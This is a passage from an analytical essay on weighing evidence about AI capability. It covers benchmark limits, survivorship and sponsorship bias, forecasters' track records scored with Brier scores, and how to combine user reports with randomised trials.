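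Even these projects are tidier than most jobs. The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring or customer service, and work whose results take months to judge. Every brief is complete enough for a stranger to finish the job without asking questions. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined the Remote Labor Index, APEX-Agents and GDPval, a similar test. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but argue that high scores would not mean AI could do a whole profession's work from beginning to end, because the tasks are well defined and self-contained. Hinchcliffe (2026), who expects AI to disrupt work on a huge scale, also warns in *The Looming Labor Cliff* against reading 41.3% as the share of the world's jobs that will disappear.

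### When scores are too low

So far the scores have mostly overstated how well AI does in use, but they can also understate it. In most of METR's comparison, the agents had one attempt and no feedback. A human programmer whose change is rejected reads the comments and tries again, and an agent can do the same. Suppose maintainers accept 40% of an agent's changes the first time, and a few lines of comment fix half of the rest. A user who writes those comments gets 70% of the changes merged. METR says its result does not show a basic limit on what agents can do, and that better prompting could probably solve many of the quality problems.

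Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that the tests attached to a real software change are often too strict, because a programmer wrote them to check one particular solution. To look for this problem, METR had maintainers review a few changes that had failed the tests, and they found a valid change for only one of 27 problems. That is reassuring about SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for bad tests, but the sample is small and other benchmarks may be worse.

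Regular users can also give an agent information that a test leaves out. A programmer can give it a page of instructions on the project's conventions, which would prevent some of the rejections in METR's study. A designer can give it last year's brochure.

As Vafa and colleagues point out, users also choose which tasks to give the model. When the Remote Labor Index was launched, AI agents' few successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. Someone who used an agent only for sound effects could have found it very useful even though it failed nearly all of the projects in the index.

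How well people do with a model, compared with its score, therefore depends partly on whether they can recognise a bad answer and know what to do about it. The maintainers could do both, but participants in the medical trial often could do neither, and a model that was right 95% of the time on its own did not help them.

### Which of the four questions can a benchmark answer?

A benchmark can measure capability if its questions have not leaked and the report states the test conditions. At a high effort setting, Fable 5.2 can complete about two-fifths of one collection of freelance projects to a professional standard. That result is not a reason to expect the same rate on a different kind of work.

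A benchmark can measure reliability only if testers run each task several times. An automation rate of 41.3% does not show whether the model would complete the same projects on a second attempt, which a client with one urgent job needs to know.

It cannot answer the question about speed, which takes a trial like METR's.

Tests built from paid work have a price for every project, but the prices alone don't show how much an agent would save a particular user. The Remote Labor Index reports the average reduction in cost across all projects, counting the saving as zero wherever the agent fails. Suppose a client has five jobs that would each cost $200, and an agent charges $50 for each and does two of them properly. By the index's method, the client saves 75% on two jobs and nothing on three, an average of 30%. But the client has paid the agent $250 and still has to pay freelancers $600 for the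 three failures. The total is $850 instead of $1,000, a saving of 15%. If checking each job takes more than $30 worth of the client's time, using the agent costs more than hiring people for all five. A freelancer who could repair the three failures in an hour each might save a great deal with the same agent.

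## Do selection and self-interest explain the disagreement?

Two groups can reason well about AI from what they have seen and still disagree. One group may consist mostly of people AI happened to help, or may gain if others believe the group's view.

### Who keeps using AI

Suppose 100 people at a firm start using an AI tool. Some save time, some lose it, and those who save time are more likely to keep the tool.

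| Effect of the tool | People who started | Still using it after three months | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves four hours a week | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Makes no difference | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Costs two hours a week | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Average saving | 1.2 hours | 2.3 hours | −0.4 hours |

A survey of current users would put the average saving at 2.3 hours, nearly twice the average for everyone who tried the tool. A survey of people who had stopped using it would find a small loss. The two groups would disagree even though every answer was accurate. If the firm surveyed its users in the first week and again after three months, the average saving would seem to nearly double, even though the tool had become no more useful to anyone. To avoid this error, the firm would have to survey the same 100 people both times, including those who had stopped.

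The 2.3-hour figure applies to a manager considering taking the tool away from its current users, while one who wants to make everyone use it should expect 1.2 hours. Selection can also hide a benefit, as it probably did in METR's second trial, where developers kept the tasks that AI helped with most out of the trial.

In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji studied 1,819 academic scientists who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Of the scientists who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), 250 scientists answered, and they were asked to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI. If all 250 came from the 1,819, only about one in seven answered. A scientist who tried a chatbot in 2024 and gave up would probably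 not have enrolled, and one who enrolled and lost interest would be less likely to fill in the survey. The 98% is therefore a poor guide to what scientists in general expect. All three researchers work for OpenAI, one as a paid contractor, but the sample would have the same problem if they did not.

Outside analysts also have a selection problem, because somebody chooses which results they read. OpenAI called its published examples of GPT-5 helping scientists "curated illustrations" and said they were not a systematic sample. An analyst can't tell from these examples, or from a collection of AI failures, how common such cases are.

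### Experts, users and the public

People who work on AI are much more positive about it than the public is. In the second half of 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts, whom it found among authors and presenters at AI conferences (*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Similarly, 47% of the experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life. When Pew asked the public again in June 2025, 10% were more excited than concerned.

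Pew asked whether AI will do good, so its results reveal little about what people think AI can do. Someone who expects AI to take their job may be concerned because they think it is very capable. The 2026 survey by Sacher and colleagues came closer to measuring beliefs about capability when it asked about Nobel-level discoveries, and there too Anthropic's staff expected far more than the public did.

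Selection could explain much of this. People seldom spend years training for a field they think is going nowhere, so many of the experts were probably optimistic before they had any expertise. Experts' views also differ by employer. In Pew's survey, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Being paid by the industry may make people trust it, or people who distrust it may stay at universities. A single survey can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they change jobs.

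Among the public, people who know less about AI may be keener to use it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found this pattern in a comparison of countries and in six further studies. They argue that AI seems magical to people who do not know how it works, especially when it does something that seems distinctly human, such as writing a poem. The pattern did not hold for tasks that seem less human, such as analysing test results.

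Tully and colleagues also found that the keenness to use AI did not come from a higher opinion of its abilities, so heavy use may not be a sign that someone rates AI highly. Some people start using AI because it amazes them, and others avoid it even though they think it works well.

The heaviest users can be both enthusiastic and critical. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, in which the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. In interviews, the company's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". OpenAI's staff have more experience with agents than almost anyone and work for a company that sells them, but neither fact fully explains this mix of answers.

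### What people gain from a conclusion

Employees and early investors who own shares in an AI company gain when other investors believe its technology will transform the economy. A translator, by contrast, gains when clients believe machine translation is unreliable. But if the same translator asks the government for protection, it helps to say that machines are about to take the work. A professor who has written a book on why language models can't reason would be embarrassed to be wrong, as would a commentator who has told 100,000 subscribers that AI will soon do everything. Either may also lose readers by changing their mind.

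Listing these interests is much easier than measuring their effects. Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, for instance, found no clear sign that critics of AI pick weak models to test. People without any such interest also make large errors, as the economists did in their forecasts for METR's 2025 trial.

The evidence on how companies present their own products is better. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collects the benchmarks that 11 AI developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one release. Developers also described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities, depending on how they wanted to present their models.

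A company can mislead in this way without publishing any false numbers. Suppose two companies have equally good models and run both on ten benchmarks, where chance decides which model does better on each. There is an 89% chance that both companies will have at least three wins to announce. If each announces only its wins, a customer who reads one announcement will think that company's model is better, and reading the other will then confuse them.

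The counts don't prove that companies hid bad results. A benchmark may appear only once because it is new, or because it tests something only one company's product does. To find out how much the selection makes the models look better than they are, someone would have to run all the models on the same tests, including the tests their developers left out.

Medical researchers have studied the effects of industry money for much longer. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) found that studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often when the manufacturer had sponsored them. At that ratio, if 60 of every 100 independent studies were favourable, about 80 of every 100 sponsored ones would be. The sponsored studies did not look worse on the usual checks of study quality.

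The difference can come from earlier choices, such as what to compare a drug with and at what dose. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) found that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of sponsored trials comparing newer antipsychotics with each other. The three results in the title cannot all be right about which drug is best, but each may come from an honestly reported trial whose design suited the sponsor.

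Drug trials are an imperfect comparison for AI. Drug companies must get a regulator's approval before selling a drug, and many countries require them to register trials in advance, so outsiders can sometimes discover that a result is missing. AI developers can usually run a benchmark without publishing the result. But anyone with access to a public model can test it within days, which is far quicker than repeating a drug trial.

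### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The leading AI companies use their own products and supply almost all the evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research. They also have a great deal to gain or lose from the answer.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It said that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but also gave reasons for caution. Researchers were running more experiments but also had much more computing power. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

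OpenAI published more figures on 18 November. The share of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without help rose from an estimated 23% in March to 46% in October, The Rundown AI reports. Results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of training-run checks but failed on 75% of complex code for inference, which means running a finished model (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

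OpenAI acknowledges that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate, and this effect could be large. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of one kind of task and 10% of another, and never improve. If 20% of the delegated tasks are of the easier kind, the overall success rate is 24%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise that share to half, the success rate becomes 45%. The agents did improve between March and October, so better task choice is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it's impossible to tell from the headline figures alone how much of the rise it accounts for.

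Google DeepMind's account in October was more modest. One heading in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and another that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) cites the same report as saying that AI produced more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, and that about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

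On 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress. He told the Financial Times that it had contributed to better models and faster releases, but he did not claim that the process runs by itself (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*).

Both accounts could be true, even though his statement sounds like a reversal. Suppose improvements become harder to find, so that a team that used to make ten a year would now make only six without AI. If it still makes ten with AI, AI is a major factor, responsible for four of the ten, but the pace has not changed. Faster releases don't prove that progress has sped up, because a company can release models more often with a smaller improvement in each. The October report also could not cover anything that happened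 after it.

The two statements also had different purposes. A finding that AI was speeding up its own development would be a warning sign in a safety report but good news for shareholders in an interview. The interview followed four model launches in five weeks, in a year when Google's parent company planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure. The different purposes may explain the difference in emphasis, but they can't show which account is closer to the truth.

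### Why an interest is a reason to check

Suppose there is a 95% chance that a company would announce that AI had sped up its research if this were true, and a 60% chance if it were false. Someone who first thought the claim as likely to be true as false should raise its probability to about 61% after the announcement. If the announcement came instead from an observer with nothing to gain, who had an 80% chance of making it if the claim were true and a 10% chance if it were false, the probability should rise to 89%. The company's announcement is much weaker evidence than the observer's, but it is still weak evidence that the claim is true, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the claim is false because the company has an interest in it.

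Motives are also too easy to find. On the weekend OpenAI published its September report, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A cynic could call both the report and the warning advertising, since calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. If OpenAI had said that AI wasn't helping with its work, the cynic could have called that an attempt to avoid regulation. Because a motive can be found for any possible statement, finding one doesn't help readers decide which statements to believe.

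Anthropic may even have understated how much AI speeds up its research. In a report published in August 2026, it said the speedup was considerable but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

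A company that has set itself a safety threshold can have reasons to prefer a lower figure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. This doesn't prove that Anthropic shaded its public statement that the figure was under two, since its central estimate was just below that. But if METR is right, readers who lowered the company's figure to correct for the usual commercial motive to overstate would have moved it in the wrong direction.

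METR knew about the private estimate because its staff had spent 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that, on tasks with clear goals, Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but it had no comparison group that worked without AI.

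METR has interests too. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It also depends on AI companies for continued access. The best protection against such pressures is to publish the evidence so that people with other interests can examine it, but METR could only partly do this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's report, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. That reason may be genuine, but outsiders still can't check how METR got from that evidence to its conclusions.

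## Whose judgements have held up?

The better way to check people's judgement of AI is to compare what they predicted with what happened, rather than to look at their motives. Someone with a motive to exaggerate may not have done so.

The two sides' predictions can be compared fairly only if they have dates, because without one, "AI will transform medicine" can never turn out false. They also need outcomes that both sides would recognise. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is to specify such outcomes. In January its author predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Some months later, when AI was proving dozens of obscure theorems, the author decided the prediction had failed, then looked more closely and found the outcome ambiguous.

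To test whether users or analysts judge AI better, researchers would also have to sort forecasters by whether their views came from using AI or from reading about it. The best studies so far have instead compared specialists with people who are good at forecasting in general.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is

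(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading maths competition for school students. A forecaster who had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025 scores (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and one who had given it 8.6% scores 0.84. If no system had managed it, they would have scored 0.001 and 0.007. This scoring method penalises a nearly certain forecaster who is wrong far more than it rewards one who is right.

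The score also gives people no reason to exaggerate. A forecaster who believes something has a 70% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.21. Claiming to be certain would raise that to 0.30.

Scores are comparable only when people have answered the same questions. When *Measurement in AI Policy* appeared, forecasters on the website Metaculus had averaged 0.146 on the resolved AI questions from a 2018–2019 tournament, which is what someone would score by giving the right answer a 62% chance every time. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives the same figure for the pooled forecasts of superforecasters, the small minority of forecasters who have done best in earlier tournaments. The two groups may still differ in skill, because one set of questions may have been much easier. Some researchers also add the error on "yes" to the error on "no", which doubles the score.

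### Specialists against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and superforecasters the same questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have since resolved. Both groups underestimated AI on all four results below.

| What AI achieved | Chance specialists gave it | Chance superforecasters gave it |
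|---|---|---|
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat all four as yes-or-no questions, the specialists' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. The specialists were clearly more accurate on these four, but across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

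The climate questions may help to explain why the specialists' advantage disappeared. The specialists' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable energy would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. It cost $7.50. The specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Specialists expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. As with the optimism of Pew's AI experts, selection could produce this pattern even if specialists had no special insight into the future.

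The four AI results are also less independent than they look, because a single advance in language models could raise all of them. Suppose one forecaster always gives rapid progress a 25% chance and another gives it 10%. If progress is rapid, the first will score better on every question about it, and if progress is slow, the second will. Under the Brier score, the forecaster whose estimate is closer to the true probability does better on average, so the first forecaster's approach is better if the true chance of rapid progress was above 17.5%. One period of rapid progress can't show whether it was, and it favours anyone who predicted more progress, whether from knowledge or temperament.

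The tournament also doesn't show whether using AI improves judgement. It took place before ChatGPT came out, when hardly anyone could have based their view of language models on daily use at work. Even now, a superforecaster may use AI agents more than an AI specialist who works on theory does.

Specialists and superforecasters both did much better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individually, they failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Such rules do well when unlikely events don't happen or quantities change slowly, as was the case for many of the questions. The no-change rule must have failed on AI benchmarks, since scores rose a great deal. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, had warned that political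 experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation in a long-running study, but suggested that steadier trends in technology might help AI experts make better forecasts.

The median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. That gap is far larger than the one between specialists and superforecasters, but the median was still no more accurate than the trend rule.

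Superforecasters also underestimated AI in an earlier experiment, which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress on benchmarks by the widest margins and were still doing so in the second year, by which time machine-learning researchers had improved. But Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd, which anybody can join, were among the best calibrated, so specialist knowledge evidently wasn't necessary for a reasonable forecast.

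### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters who follow AI closely have sometimes predicted the next year's test scores very accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with the results.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
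| SWE-bench Verified (programming problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's respondents were much better at predicting benchmark results than at predicting what would happen outside benchmarks. Revenue was nearly twice what they expected, partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure, while public concern was less than a third of what they expected.

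Most of the 421 respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, and they had found the survey through a newsletter or X. Many probably used AI heavily but also read a lot about it, so their success doesn't show which source of evidence is better. Most also believed that AI was advancing fast, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 were very slightly less accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, too, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no relationship with people's views of long-run risk, so someone who correctly predicts next year's benchmark scores could still be badly wrong about 2040.

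People who follow AI less closely than these 421 expected much less progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, slightly. Todd chose which forecasts to compare and has long argued that human-level AI could arrive by 2030, but he also reports his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, more than most of his forecasting panel expected. The 421 had predicted 40% for the end of 2025. The score had passed 90% by September 2026.

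AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone, including specialists. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million prize each, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, as Todd reports, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a problem like the Millennium ones by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he thought answering hard questions with known answers might be very different from having new ideas. That is a reasonable doubt about a benchmark, but here it led him to underrate AI.

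The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports newer results from that panel, which includes experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked them to forecast the longest METR time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, using a stricter version that requires success on 80% of tasks instead of half. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's end-of-year forecast and was less than half an hour below the other two.

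Superforecasters no longer expect less than specialists on this measure. The median superforecaster thought a model would reach eight hours by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the public. Specialists were more optimistic than generalists in 2022, but that may no longer be true.

### Predictions that came too early

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks loud public predictions. By September, five of its 11 had come due, and only the one about the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The other four were too optimistic about AI:

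- AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The first came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the others from the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI. They all knew a great deal about how AI works, but Hinton presumably knew much less about everything else a radiologist does.

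Five predictions are too few to give a useful success rate, and highly publicised predictions are probably bolder than most. The count also treats a prediction that comes true three months late the same as one that never does. Todd measures the delay instead, and suggests that what company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. By that estimate, they were right about the direction, but what they predicted could take three times as long as they expected. Such a delay matters much more to an employer who has already dismissed staff than to someone deciding whether to learn to use a tool.

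Whether a prediction held up also depends on how its terms are defined. The Ledger counts the prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. Karpathy would have agreed, but Willison might not have, because he defines "agent" more loosely.

Some older predictions about AI missed by decades. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon as writing in 1965 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do." In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but that took until 1997. Simon and Newell had built some of the first AI programs, so their mistakes did not come from a lack of practical experience. The archive collects only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often predictions of that period came true.

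A more detailed test comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so that a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. They had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, and the best model got 74.5%. By July 2026 they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

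Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and the result depends on how they average it. The 65% figure weights broad categories of prediction equally. Weighting individual predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they consider this a worse guide. Either way, progress was slower overall than the scenario predicted, but the scenario underestimated revenue. Todd notes that it predicted revenue of $38 billion a year for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

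Predictions that AI would have little effect on the wider economy by now have held up better. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on output or employment by this point, and he reports that there have been none. Someone could therefore have been quite wrong about AI's abilities in 2026 but quite right about its effect on the economy, or the reverse.

### Changes of mind

Many people have also revised their forecasts, but a revision shows only that the forecaster now thinks the old forecast was wrong, and the new one may be just as wrong.

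Karpathy's change of mind is the best documented among direct users. In October 2025 he thought people were exaggerating what coding agents could do. When an interviewer asked him about the bottlenecks, he answered, "Actually making it work." FutureSearch (2025) quoted that answer in a post on what was holding agents back. The forecasting company had contributed to *AI 2027* and had expected superhuman coding systems to take about three times as long as other contributors expected. In December, as Ma reports, Karpathy went from writing 80% of his code himself to delegating 80% of it, and by March he had hardly typed a line of code in months.

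Karpathy mainly revised his judgement of the tools he had. It is too early to test his forecast that agents would need a decade to work like employees. Outside analysts who rely on an expert user's opinion risk it soon being out of date. FutureSearch quoted Karpathy correctly, but within about two months he was working in the opposite way.

Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have also raised their expectations, though by less. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, they estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the difference between them. About three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one level, but 15% moved up by more than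 that and 11% moved down by more than that.

The AI Futures Project has moved much further. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The same month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

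Karpathy changed his mind by using agents, while Lifland and colleagues changed theirs mainly by reading METR's report on how much faster Anthropic's AI was improving. They calculated from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had given that less than a 4% chance by November 2026. A surprise of that size is a good reason either to change the model or to doubt the measurement. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and outsiders can't examine much of the evidence. If several groups revise their forecasts after reading the same report, their agreement adds little to the evidence in the report.

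These new forecasts will be hard to score even when their dates arrive. A company may never have to choose between AI researchers and the best human ones, so it may be impossible to tell which it would prefer. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028. If it doesn't, the forecaster who said 35% will have a Brier score of 0.12 and the one who said 65% will have 0.42, and if it does, the scores will be reversed.

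## How should policymakers combine the two kinds of evidence?

Officials who must make decisions about AI this year cannot wait to find out whose forecasts were right. They have reports from people who use AI and studies by people who test it, and the two often disagree. It helps to ask first what each source could prove if it were completely accurate, and then how far to trust it.

### Possibility, rate and effect

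One checked demonstration is enough to prove that AI can do something. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published one on 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network without human help, using routes that nobody had planted for them. The first success disproved the claim that no AI could do this, regardless of how many experts had made it.

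A success rate is meaningful only for a defined sample. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of doing that, so the real rate is probably higher. But that rate applies to one simulated network and to models with their safeguards against cyber misuse switched off, so it doesn't measure how often the public version would break into a hospital's network.

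To learn how much AI models help attackers, testers would have to compare attackers who use them with similar attackers who don't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a successful demonstration reveals little about when a system will attempt the task or whether its deployment would allow the harm.

A failed test proves less about what a model can do than a successful one. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not break into AISI's network in any attempt, but it might have succeeded with better prompts or tools. A user's story about a deleted database, if somebody has checked it, shows the same thing as AISI's first successful run, which is that something can happen but not how often.

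The main sources of evidence on AI therefore have different blind spots, which METR set out in its 2026 survey report.

| Source | What it does well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Anyone can rerun them cheaply and compare models | They favour tasks that are easy to score, and may overstate results in use |
| Randomised trials | They compare work with and without AI | They are expensive, and may not measure the quantity a policymaker cares about |
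| Records of ordinary use | They are large and cover many kinds of work | Users choose the tasks, and nobody knows what would have happened without AI |
| Surveys | They are cheap and can ask about almost anything | People find complicated questions about quantities hard to answer |

METR expects trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because somebody has to do the comparison tasks the slow way.

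Surveys have tended to find larger gains from AI than experiments have. Some of the difference may come from improvements in AI rather than from user bias. METR points out that most of the relevant experiments, apart from its own, date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the surveys from 2025 or later.

Asking workers what they would give up to keep AI is not much more reliable than asking how much faster it makes them. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because much of the benefit of a worker's AI use goes to the employer. It suggests that a future survey actually take the tools away from some respondents for a month, and question managers as well as the people doing the work.

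### Why 400 users may be little better than four

Suppose a benefits agency wants to know how many hours a day an AI tool would save a typical caseworker. We can think of each report it receives as

report = truth + shared bias + individual error.

Individual errors differ from person to person. One caseworker had an easy week, another a bad one, and with enough reports these errors cancel out. A shared bias affects every report from the same source. All the users may mistake ease for speed, for instance, or all the analysts may have read studies of old models. If *s* is the typical size of an individual error, *n* the number of reports and *t* the agency's uncertainty about the shared bias, then the variance of the source's average, meaning its expected squared error, is

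*s*²/*n* + *t*².

If *s* is 0.5 hours and *t* is 0.3 hours, asking 400 users instead of four cuts the variance only from 0.153 to 0.091, and the typical error from 23 minutes to 18. Asking another 40,000 would still leave the typical error at 18 minutes.

A second source can do much more. Say the agency also finds four published trials, with an *s* of 0.4 and a *t* of 0.2, so that the variance of their average is 0.08. If the two sources' biases are unrelated, the best weight for the users is the trials' variance divided by the sum of both variances:

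0.08 / (0.153 + 0.08) ≈ 34%.

The four trials get 66% of the weight and the four users get 34%. If the users report saving 1.2 hours a day and the trials found 0.4, the combined estimate is about 40 minutes a day. Its variance is 0.052, which is lower than the variance of an estimate from 400 users alone. Even if all 400 users had answered, they should get only 47% of the weight, although they would have supplied 99% of the reports.

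### Where the weights would come from

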